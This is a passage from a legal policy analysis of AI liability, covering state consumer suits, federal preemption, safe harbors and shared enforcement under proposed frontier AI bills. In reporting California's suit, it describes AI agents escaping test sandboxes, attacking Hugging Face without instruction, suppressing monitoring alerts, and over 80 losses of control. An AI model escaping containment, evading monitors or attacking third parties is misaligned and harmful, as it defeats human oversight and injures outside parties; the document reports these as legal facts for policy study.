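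Courts have barely begun to decide how these doctrines apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide go forward against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling.

Professional licensing lets states regulate AI use through the people they already supervise. California's SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026, lets lawyers use generative AI as an aid but prohibits them from delegating the practice of law to it. A lawyer who breaks the rule can face discipline, regardless of which company made the model. Illinois had gone further in August 2025 by barring companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

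The states are also large customers. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 requires state agencies to follow the state's AI policies when they buy systems that use high-risk AI. The Supreme Court limited this purchasing power in 1986, when it struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. The Court found that the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had left to a federal board. A state that refused to buy a model because it failed the state's own security tests would have a stronger legal position than one that boycotted all of a developer's products to punish the developer.

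### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC is the first big test of how far these general laws reach into frontier development. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the case on November 16 in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court, with claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

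California can win a consumer-law claim against OpenAI without proving a violation of SB 53, the state's own frontier statute. If it did prove one, it could use the violation to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the consumer law. State officials had already concluded that the July incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so general law may reach conduct that the specialized statute misses.

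In its deception claim, California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental models while it removed safeguards during tests and broke its own internal policies. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

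OpenAI has a stronger defense against this claim than it would have in a case about teenagers. Parents choose a chatbot partly because they believe it is safe for their children, but few customers choose one because of how its maker isolates unreleased models. If the promise didn't affect anyone's decision, it may not be material. California could respond that businesses give OpenAI's agents access to their networks, and would hesitate to do so if they knew similar agents had broken into someone else's.

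An unfairness claim avoids this difficulty because Hugging Face could not reasonably have protected itself from an experiment it did not know about. A public nuisance claim also avoids it. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air, and a court can order the person responsible to remove it. The state's theory is that inadequately guarded experiments endanger everyone who relies on a connected computer.

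Courts disagree about whether nuisance law reaches this far. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law should not regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's agents attacked a third party directly, so California's case against OpenAI resembles a pollution case more than the paint and opioid cases do. It is harder to show that the danger continues and that the public as a whole shares it.

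### When a consumer claim reaches model design

Other plaintiffs have asked for much more. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's consumer law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their aim as halting further development.

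The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe and concedes that the defendants "have been frank" about it, so the nonprofits can't easily claim deception. They need a court to hold that frontier development itself is unlawful or unfair. They also have to show that they lost money or property, a condition California voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. The state's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that a doctors' association could sue because the association had diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy.

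Orders like these could undo a federal settlement. The July FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders apply only to a "federal actor", in the words of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so they would not bind a state judge. If an Iowa court found consumer fraud, it could forbid OpenAI to develop a certain kind of model for years, without making any of the findings the Secretary of Commerce would need to suspend a model for 90 days. OpenAI trains the same models for the whole country, so one county court's order would in practice affect customers in all 50 states.

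The Supreme Court accepted a version of this objection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he sued its maker over the design. The Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the device blocked the suit. It reasoned that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients the same design saved. An AI developer could make the same argument about a jury that hears from a bereaved family but not from the people a chatbot has helped.

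State litigation can also lead to nationwide regulation without a judge ordering it. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters. If a group of attorneys general settled with the five leading AI companies on how to test models, the terms could matter more than the federal standards, and Congress would have had no part in writing them.

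The states reply that companies of every kind change their designs after losing lawsuits. A carmaker that pays damages over a dangerous fuel tank will redesign the tank, but the verdict doesn't set a federal safety standard. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), cigarette companies argued that a federal labeling law displaced a suit under Maine's consumer statute over "light" cigarettes. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. Maine's statute imposed a general duty not to deceive, which the companies could have met by telling the truth. OpenAI could likewise have met that duty by promising less or by guarding its tests as it said it did.

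Lawsuits also bring out facts that regulators miss. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection sue the manufacturer, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. Similarly, California's investigation led OpenAI to give the attorney general a count of more than 80 losses of control, which no reporting law had produced.

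Whether a case is regulation or ordinary accountability depends on the claim and the order that follows. The table sorts hypothetical orders against OpenAI by how much they would control. Some go beyond what California has asked for.

| Possible court order | What OpenAI would have to change | Overlap with federal standards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop promising constant oversight of tests | Its public statements | None |
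| Pay penalties and give up profits | Nothing directly | Slight |
| Prevent test agents from entering other companies' systems | Its safeguards, by any method it chooses | Moderate |
| Use a specified type of sandbox and monitoring software | Its research environment | Heavy |
| Stop developing self-improving models | Its research program | Almost complete |

The first two orders are ordinary consumer protection. The last two put a judge in the federal regulator's place, with less technical help and no access to classified information. The middle one is the hardest because it requires a result that any responsible company would accept, but a judge would have to decide whether each later escape broke the order.

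How much a state order would disrupt federal regulation also depends on what the federal government has already decided. In *Riegel*, federal experts typically spent over a thousand hours reviewing a device of the class at issue before approving it. No federal official has approved OpenAI's test environment, and under the July bill none would have to. A private assessor would judge it, and the government would act only in an emergency. The objection to state orders would be much stronger under the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would test models before internal use. Today a state order would not override any federal decision, so California's suit is hard to fault on this ground.

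### Ways to contain the overlap

Congress could leave state courts free to award money, stop false statements and require specific results, but bar them from prescribing how a developer trains or tests a frontier model. A court could then order that ChatGPT refer suicidal users to a hotline, since OpenAI could comply with a filter or by retraining, but it could not order OpenAI to retrain the model on a particular data set.

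However, some results leave a company no real choice of method. If nobody knew how to confine the most capable agents, an order to keep them off other people's networks would amount to a ban on testing them. Limiting orders to results could also hurt the public when a company has shown that it won't fix a problem on its own. A narrow exception would help by letting a court prescribe a method after the company had violated an order that set only a result.

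The statute should cover settlements too, or states could use the threat of penalties to get terms that a judge could not impose. It should not ban such terms outright, because a company may reasonably prefer a detailed agreement to years of litigation. Congress could instead let the federal regulator object in court to any settlement that dictates frontier training or testing, and leave the final decision to the judge.

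Consultation is a milder approach. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, a state attorney general must generally notify the Federal Trade Commission before suing, and the commission may intervene. An AI statute could apply the same rule when a state sues under its own law for an order that would affect how a company develops a frontier model. The federal regulator could then tell the judge that a proposed sandbox has a known weakness, or that two states were seeking incompatible orders.

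The regulator could delay state cases, especially if the administration sides with the companies. Congress should give it perhaps 30 days to respond, deny it a veto, and keep it out of cases that concern only advertising or refunds. A state should also be able to ask for a temporary order immediately when AI agents are attacking someone's network.

State courts could also give weight to federal findings. Texas product liability law is a useful model. It presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standard for the risk in question. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. In an AI case, a current federal finding that a developer's safeguards were adequate could create a similar presumption that the developer is not liable on unfairness and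 nuisance claims.

For a court to credit a federal finding, the finding would have to address the same danger as the state's claim. A clean annual audit under the July bill, for example, would be weak evidence that a company's safeguards are good. A federal finding should have no effect on a deception claim, because a company with excellent safeguards can still lie about them. If courts credit favorable findings, they should credit unfavorable ones too. A state that obtained an assessor's failing report could then use it to show that the company knew of the danger.

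Giving weight to federal findings is probably the best of these approaches to start with, because it protects companies only to the extent that an assessor has examined their work. If the Commerce Department never licensed an assessor, there would be no findings and state courts would proceed as they do now. A limit on injunctions would bind the states from the first day, whether or not anyone had examined a company's work, so Congress should delay it until the federal regulator can itself require a developer to repair its safeguards. Consultation requires few resources and could begin immediately.

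### Models below the federal threshold

None of these limits should apply to models that the federal standards don't cover, since there would be no federal judgment to protect. This leaves the states a great deal to do. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law over harm to children, and the company is probably too small to have trained a model with 10^26 operations. A start-up could adapt a free model and sell it as a licensed therapist for $30 a month. The state attorney general could stop the advertising, get subscribers their money back and refer the company to the licensing board without knowing how the model was trained.

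If Congress kept the computing threshold, the limits on suits would apply in full to a model just above it but not at all to a similar Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Congress could mostly remove this inconsistency by covering companies based on their spending and lowering the computing threshold.

Consumer law offers little protection against a small but dangerous biology model. Its maker may have deceived nobody, and refunds would be useless after an outbreak. A state could try suing for nuisance before an outbreak, but it would need to prove a danger that its own staff can't assess. It could also pass a law requiring outside tests, because the July bill's ban on new audit duties covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models. Few states could enforce such a law well without federal help.

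The more common problem will be that states overlook small companies. Platformer reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI, while hundreds of small chatbot companies are unlikely to hear from any state until a customer is badly hurt. An attorney general with ten lawyers on technology cases will pick the defendant with the most users and money. States that want to police the rest will need cheaper methods, such as a public complaint system, standard subpoenas and small fixed penalties for false claims about safety.

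## Designing the safe harbor: what compliance with federal standards earns

A developer that meets every federal standard can still lose a lawsuit under state consumer protection law. A safe harbor determines how much the developer's compliance counts under state law. It might only spare the developer from filing a duplicate form, or it might require a judge to dismiss the whole suit.

### Five kinds of protection

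Under *deemed compliance*, a company that meets a federal duty automatically satisfies the equivalent state duty, but it gets no protection against any other claim. For example, a developer that reports stolen model weights to the Commerce Department would not have to report the theft again to California.

Under a *rebuttable presumption of reasonable care*, the court assumes that a compliant company was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise. This matters in negligence cases, such as a suit over a model's cyberattack. Injured people already have to prove carelessness in most such cases, so the presumption adds little unless the statute also demands unusually strong evidence or limits the ways to overcome it.

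An *affirmative defense* requires the company to prove that it complied. A company that does so wins even if the other side has proved everything else. Since 2018, Ohio has offered this kind of defense to businesses sued in tort over data breaches if their security programs follow a recognized standard.

A *penalty cap* leaves the company liable but limits what it pays the state. *Immunity* stops the case, usually before the company has to hand over internal documents. Since 1996, federal law has given websites immunity from most claims over what their users post. An affirmative defense normally lets the state examine the company's records before a court accepts that the company complied.

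| Protection | What the company must prove | What the other side must prove | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | That it met the federal rule | Any other claim, in the usual way | Everything except the duplicated duty |
| Presumption of reasonable care | That it met the federal standards | That it was careless anyway | All claims, though those about carelessness are harder to win |
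| Affirmative defense | That it met the federal standards | Its ordinary case | Claims the defense doesn't cover |
| Penalty cap | That it qualifies for the cap | The violation | Refunds, court orders and limited penalties |
| Immunity | That it belongs to the protected group | That an exception applies | Only the exceptions |

### Examples from state and federal texts

California's SB 53 already provides for deemed compliance in incident reporting. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. Breaking those rules also violates SB 53, so California can still punish a company that fails to report. The provision has been in force since January 2026, but Congress has enacted no reporting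 law for Cal OES to designate. Because the provision covers only incident reports, a developer would still have to give California a safety plan and summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

Texas's TRAIGA, also in force since January 2026, has a defense loosely linked to the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes voluntary technical standards. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing or a complaint. Following the NIST framework matters only if the company found the violation through an internal review. Even then, the company can follow another recognized framework instead, and nobody has to certify that it did. The law separately presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows any framework.

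The Texas approach sensibly rewards companies for looking for problems. But NIST's framework suggests ways to manage risk without setting a level of safety that a model must reach. A federal safe harbor for frontier models would need a standard that companies can fail to meet.

Utah negotiates protection with individual companies. Under a 2024 law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement that reduces fines, gives a company time to fix violations, or specifies when it must compensate users. An agreement lasts up to a year and can be extended once. In 2025 the legislature extended the program until July 2027. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews some prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system renews prescriptions on its own.

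Individual agreements suit an experiment like Doctronic's, where the state can tailor the conditions to a known danger. They are also practical for the five or so leading frontier companies. But an official who negotiates privately with each company can favor one of them, and competitors may not learn what that company promised. In a federal version, the government should publish every agreement and offer the same terms to any company that meets the same conditions.

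California's SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have had the state designate private expert bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used the certificates to defend themselves in suits over injuries or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. The July FRONTIER Act uses a similar system of licensed private assessors but doesn't give developers that defense.

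Sen. Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House science office for waivers of federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Congress has not enacted the bill. It would not solve the problem of overlapping state duties, because a company with a waiver would still have to obey state law.

Two other bills would go much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", even those caused by its negligence, if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion in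 property damage. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The shield would end if Congress passed overlapping requirements. Illinois later enacted SB 315 instead.

The RISE Act, which Sen. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in 2025, covers mistakes that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI in their work. According to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, developers would receive immunity in exchange for disclosing how they trained and tested their models, while professionals would remain liable for malpractice. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

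Even the RISE Act leaves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation intact. A draft statute by Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would bar state rules on AI developers for three years but also preserve common law and consumer protection. Congress could therefore exclude fraud from a safe harbor and remain consistent with proposals from some of the industry's allies.

### Who gets immunity under the July FRONTIER Act

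The July bill gives immunity to the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess very large developers. Under the U.S. House text, an IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model is immune from all federal and state claims for losses resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of that model. The only exception is a federal suit over a death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct.

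That exception is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and can't demand the IVO's documents until the judge has had a chance to dismiss the case. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules can't be found to have committed willful misconduct, whatever its motives.

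Suppose an IVO skips half its planned tests because it is short of staff, then approves a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital chain. If the attack costs the chain $1.2 billion but injures nobody, the chain can't sue the IVO. Even if 60 patients die, their families will probably lose, because carelessness is not a wrongful purpose. Oddly, the wording could give families more recourse after a smaller attack. One that killed ten patients might not count as a catastrophic risk coming true, so their families could sue for ordinary negligence.

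The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything important in its reports. But the fines in that section apply only to developers, so the main sanction for a dishonest IVO is losing its license. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private AI verification, calling for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, they would answer for those outcomes to the Commerce Department but hardly at all to the people harmed.

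Some protection is justified because an IVO earning $20 million a year could not buy insurance against a multibillion-dollar loss, and few firms would enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on liability would address this better than immunity. If liability for careless work were capped at ten times the annual fee the developer pays, an IVO paid $20 million would risk at most $200 million. It could insure much of that, and its insurer would have reason to check its methods.

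Developers get no comparable shield. Three provisions come closest to one:

- A developer doesn't violate the ban on false transparency reports if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.
- Federal officials must use the emergency-order procedure if they want to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.
- States can't impose new duties in the bill's three subjects, as discussed earlier.

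None of these blocks an injured person's suit or a state fraud case, and the last two don't depend on whether the developer has met the federal standards.

The bill also doesn't specify what an IVO's approval means in court. In most states, obeying a safety regulation is evidence that a company was careful but doesn't prove it. A favorable report would therefore probably help a developer without deciding the case.

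IVO immunity might even increase a developer's costs. Defendants can often make others who contributed to an injury pay part of the damages. With immunity in place, a developer that lost a $2 billion case could not recover anything from an IVO that had missed the flaw. In some states a jury can also assign part of the blame to someone who is immune, which would reduce what the victims receive.

### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals to expand liability

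The SAFE AI Act would increase developers' liability. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe an "ambitious liability regime" that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says companies would also face civil penalties for violations, so a developer might have to pay both the government and the people its model harmed.

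The sponsors seem to have in mind cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being instructed to. To win an ordinary negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's sandbox fell below a reasonable standard, and experts have not agreed on one. If the SAFE rule applies regardless of how careful OpenAI was, Hugging Face would mainly have to prove that the agents carried out the attack and how much it cost.

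The rule would do less for people who use a chatbot themselves. A teenager whom ChatGPT encouraged to attempt suicide is a user and probably not a third party, so the family would still depend on state law. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital might also fall outside the rule, because the user intended the attack even if the developer didn't.

Liability without proof of carelessness would also make some safe harbors useless. A presumption that OpenAI took reasonable care wouldn't help if the company were liable regardless of its care. If Congress adopted such a rule and still wanted to reward compliance, it would have to limit damages or excuse particular kinds of harm.

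SAFE is one of several proposals to make lawsuits easier. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. Trahan also co-wrote the July FRONTIER Act and is its lead Democrat, so she evidently doesn't regard federal oversight as a substitute for lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Sens. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue developers and restrict contract terms that limit their liability.

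The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, has written a model state law that would go further. Victims of an AI catastrophe could recover damages from a frontier developer without proving negligence or a defect, and would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. Developers could not make customers cover the cost or force victims into private arbitration. One stated purpose of the model law is to put the cost of a catastrophe on those "whose activity creates the risk". A federal safe harbor broad enough to cover injury claims would defeat that purpose in any state that passed the law.

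### Illustration: one misleading claim under five designs

Suppose a company meets every federal standard for frontier models. It tells 200,000 users in one state that independent doctors have tested its chatbot's medical advice, but no doctor has. Each user pays $20. State law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation, and the judge counts each user as one violation and imposes the maximum:

200,000 × $2,500 = $500 million

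Refunds would add $4 million. The table shows the penalty if the safe harbor covers only duties about catastrophic risk, and if it covers every state claim about the company's models. Both cases assume a $10 million penalty cap.

| Protection | Penalty under a narrow harbor | Penalty under a broad harbor | Refunds under a broad harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | $500 million | $0 | None |
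| Presumption of reasonable care | $500 million | $500 million | $4 million |
| Affirmative defense | $500 million | $0 | None |
| Penalty cap | $500 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Immunity | $500 million | $0 | None |

The choice of design makes no difference under a narrow harbor, because a false claim about doctors has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Under a broad harbor, three of the designs let the company keep the money it made by lying. The presumption wouldn't help the company, because a state usually doesn't have to prove carelessness in a deception case. It might matter in a state like Florida, where penalties depend on what a company knew or should have known, but this company surely knew it had hired no doctors.

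The broad harbors that produce the same penalty would still work differently. To use the affirmative defense, the company would have to prove its federal compliance, and the state might find a concealed incident in its records. Immunity could end the case before anyone saw those records. But negotiators who argue only about the type of protection may miss the more important choice of which claims it covers.

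### The case for safe harbors

The main argument for a safe harbor is that it gives developers certainty. A developer might secure its weights exactly as federal experts recommend and then face a jury that thinks it should have done more. A jury in another state might disagree, and the developer can't design one model to satisfy both. In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI called liability a critical tool for addressing AI risks but warned that existing law may produce inconsistent results and penalize the wrong actors.

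Fear of lawsuits can also drive useful companies out of a market. In the early 1990s, patients injured by jaw implants sued DuPont, which had made only a raw material in them. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and some other suppliers stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers whose materials met the agreed specifications. A careful developer of a medical or security model could leave the market for the same reason DuPont did, though the leading AI companies have kept releasing products while facing dozens of suits.

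A safe harbor can also give companies a reason to accept inspections that the law doesn't require. The July bill requires only very large developers to hire an IVO. Suppose a smaller company believes it has a 4% chance each year of losing a $2 billion case, for an expected loss of $80 million a year. If passing an assessment would lower that chance to 2.5%, the expected loss would fall by $30 million, to $50 million, and the company should be willing to pay $20 million for the assessment. If Congress let IVOs accept volunteers, the government would learn about a developer it would otherwise have left alone.

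Testing creates legal risks because a company that looks for dangers produces documents that a plaintiff can use against it, while a company that never tests can more plausibly deny that it knew of a problem. Protecting companies that test and fix what they find would offset this advantage of not testing.

These arguments support rewarding companies for good safeguards, but not necessarily with immunity. A presumption that is hard to overcome would give careful companies much of the same certainty while still letting victims of careless ones sue.

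### The case against

Companies might do only what a safe harbor requires. The text of Illinois SB 3444 shows how little that could be. A developer's protocol must include an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take" when a model reaches a danger threshold, and must describe "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors. A developer could apparently say it will use no outside assessors, promise nothing definite, and still qualify for protection after 100 deaths, unless a court found that it had acted recklessly.

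Protection can also preserve a weak standard. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No statute required tugs to have radios, and few owners supplied them. A federal appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution. If compliance with the rules had been a complete defense, the owner would have won and other owners would have had less reason to buy radios.

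The danger is greater in AI because the technology changes quickly. After three years at the pace METR reported in November, models could complete software tasks roughly a thousand times as long as they could at the start. A safeguard that was adequate at the start could be useless by the end and still protect the company in court. Companies that had built their systems around the old standard would also lobby to keep it.

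The most serious objection is that a safe harbor could leave victims without compensation. Regulators' fines go to the government, so if a safe harbor blocks lawsuits, victims such as a hospital or a grieving family bear the cost of a failure they could not have prevented. Congress has sometimes guaranteed compensation when it limits liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. None of the AI shield bills described above includes a fund like that.

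OpenAI's position has moved in this direction. In April it supported SB 3444, but its June blueprint for federal law endorsed liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this principle the backstop that would attach consequences to the blueprint's other obligations, but objects that OpenAI did not turn it into a workable standard or define "severe risk".

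### Terms for earning and losing protection

The objections to immunity are much stronger than those to deemed compliance, which takes nothing away from victims. A federal statute could use deemed compliance for duplicate plans, audits and incident reports. For negligence claims, it could add a presumption in the developer's favor that lasts only while a licensed assessor's favorable finding is current. It should not give developers a complete defense or immunity.

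The presumption should cover only the dangers that an IVO has examined. Consumer fraud, false advertising and refunds should be outside the safe harbor, and the statute should list these exclusions. Otherwise, a company could argue that a case about a false safety claim is really about its safeguards.

A company should earn the presumption only by showing that an assessor with full access to the evidence tested its safeguards and found them adequate. Publishing a plan should not be enough. An injured person could then overcome the presumption by showing that the company ignored a newer danger or a cheap precaution. This would let a court hold a company liable despite its compliance, much as Judge Hand in The T.J. Hooper held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them.

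Congress could tie the presumption to the reports that the July bill would require from IVOs:

| Event | Effect on the presumption |
|---|---|
| An IVO finds the safeguards adequate | Starts, for the models and dangers examined |
| Six months pass without a new favorable report | Ends until the next one |
| The developer substantially modifies a model | Ends for that model until an IVO examines the change |
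| The IVO withdraws its finding | Ends for later conduct |
| The developer files a report a day late by mistake | Continues, though the developer may owe a fine |
| The developer knowingly misleads the IVO or the government | Ends from the date of the false statement |
| The developer conceals a critical safety incident | Ends from the date the report was due |

A developer that loses its protection for dishonesty has to lose it retroactively. Suppose a developer learns on March 2 that someone has stolen its weights, hides the theft, and a journalist exposes it in September. If the company lost its protection only from September, hiding the theft would have kept it protected for six more months. It should instead lose the protection from March 5, when the 72-hour report was due, and have to defend its conduct since then without the presumption. Deemed compliance with the duty it broke should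 end from the same date, so that the state could penalize the missing report.

An honest mistake should not have the same result. If it did, companies would report less candidly and argue over every uncertain detail, because one wrong sentence could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. The July bill's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a suitable test.

The court hearing the case should decide whether the company has lost its protection. If only the Commerce Department could decide, an administration friendly to the company could preserve the protection by doing nothing. Courts in different states might disagree about the same concealed incident, but a company can avoid that risk by reporting the incident.

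The arrangement should expire after about five years unless Congress renews it. By then Congress would have evidence on whether protected companies had fewer incidents than others and whether any assessor had refused approval. If every company passed every assessment, Congress would have good reason to think the standard was too low.

Congress could include these terms in any of the three newest bills, although all of them let stronger state laws survive. The states could also act before Congress does. New York and Illinois could each accept federal incident reports on the same conditions as California, and all three could do the same for safety plans and audits. Each state could withdraw its acceptance if federal enforcement weakened. Companies would have less certainty than under a federal guarantee, but they would not have to wait for Congress to settle the argument over preemption.

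## Sharing enforcement between federal and state attorneys general

Congress can let states enforce the federal standards. The July FRONTIER Act would allow state attorneys general to sue developers under the federal statute, whereas the at least ten states that sued OpenAI in 2026 did so under their own consumer protection laws. Under the Act, Ohio could sue a developer for reporting stolen model weights to the federal government a week late, even if nobody in Ohio had seen a false advertisement.

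State attorneys general are unlikely to accept the power to enforce federal law as a replacement for state law. In May 2026, 44 of them opposed a federal child-safety bill because they believed it would stop them from enforcing their own states' rules, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Bipartisan AG Group Opposes Federal KIDS Act for Curtailing Authority* (2026).

The power still matters because the July bill may end state reporting and audit requirements, and the federal government might not enforce their replacements. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

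### Opting in, receiving reports and suing

A state attorney general would first opt in, since Congress can't order state officials to enforce a federal law. The U.S. House bill has separate opt-ins for reports from developers and from the licensed assessors, or IVOs. Only an attorney general who has opted in may sue.

Under the bill, states would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may" write those regulations but doesn't have to. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three sets of rules with 180-day deadlines, and the opt-in rules aren't among them. An Under Secretary who disliked state enforcement could delay the rules and then argue that no state had validly opted in. Congress could prevent this by letting a state opt in by letter, effective 30 days later whether or not the rules exist.

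A state that opted in would get incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries. It would also get audit and IVO reports, but apparently with the developer's redactions. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can demand the full IVO report, but the states can't. A state that thinks a redaction hides too much can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary must do so within 30 days. The bill gives the state no appeal if the Under Secretary sides with the developer.

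Suppose the reports show that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons risks that it had promised in its safety plan. Before suing, the state would send the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary written notice and a copy of its complaint. The bill sets no waiting period, so the state could file minutes after giving notice. If the state decides that advance notice isn't feasible, it must send both documents when it files.

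The state could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and an order making the company comply. Because the bill requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, a judge could order the company to run the missing test. A state could also collect $10,000 a day from a large developer that failed to register. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order against a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day.

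States may struggle to gather evidence for these suits because the bill gives them no power to demand documents before suing, and their subpoena power under state consumer law may not cover a purely federal violation. They may also struggle to show standing, since federal courts, which hear most suits over federal penalties, require a plaintiff to show its own injury. A state that had opted in could argue that it was injured by not receiving a report it was entitled to, but that argument is weaker when the company broke a promise in its safety plan. Congress should therefore expressly authorize states to sue on behalf of residents whom a violation endangers.

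### When the Justice Department sues too

After a state gives notice, the US Attorney General may intervene in the case, joining it with the right to be heard on every issue and to appeal. The state keeps control of its own claims.

The federal government can also file a case. If it sues first, no state may sue the same company over the same violations while the federal case is pending. If a state sued first, the court must pause the state's case on the violations the two suits share. For example, New York might sue over a late incident report and a skipped test. If the Justice Department then sued over the late report alone, New York could continue its claim about the test.

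The stay lifts if a court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits", for example because the government filed in the wrong court. If the government loses at trial, the company will argue that the result binds the states too.

The section on incident reports contains a drafting error. Its ban on new state suits applies when the US Attorney General sues "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) authorizes suits by states. Read literally, the ban would never apply to a late incident report. A judge would probably treat this as a mistake because the matching provision on IVOs has the right cross-reference, but Congress should fix it.

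### COPPA and the Dodd-Frank Act

Much of this procedure comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which limits what websites may collect from children under 13. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives states more independence.

| | COPPA | Dodd-Frank | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before suing | To the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | To the bureau, normally 10 days ahead | To the US Attorney General, with no set period |
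| Federal right to intervene | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of a federal suit on new state suits | Bars them | None | Bars them |
| Effect on state suits already filed | None | None | Pauses them |
| Main remedies for states | Court orders and compensation for residents | Court orders, refunds and penalties | Court orders and penalties |

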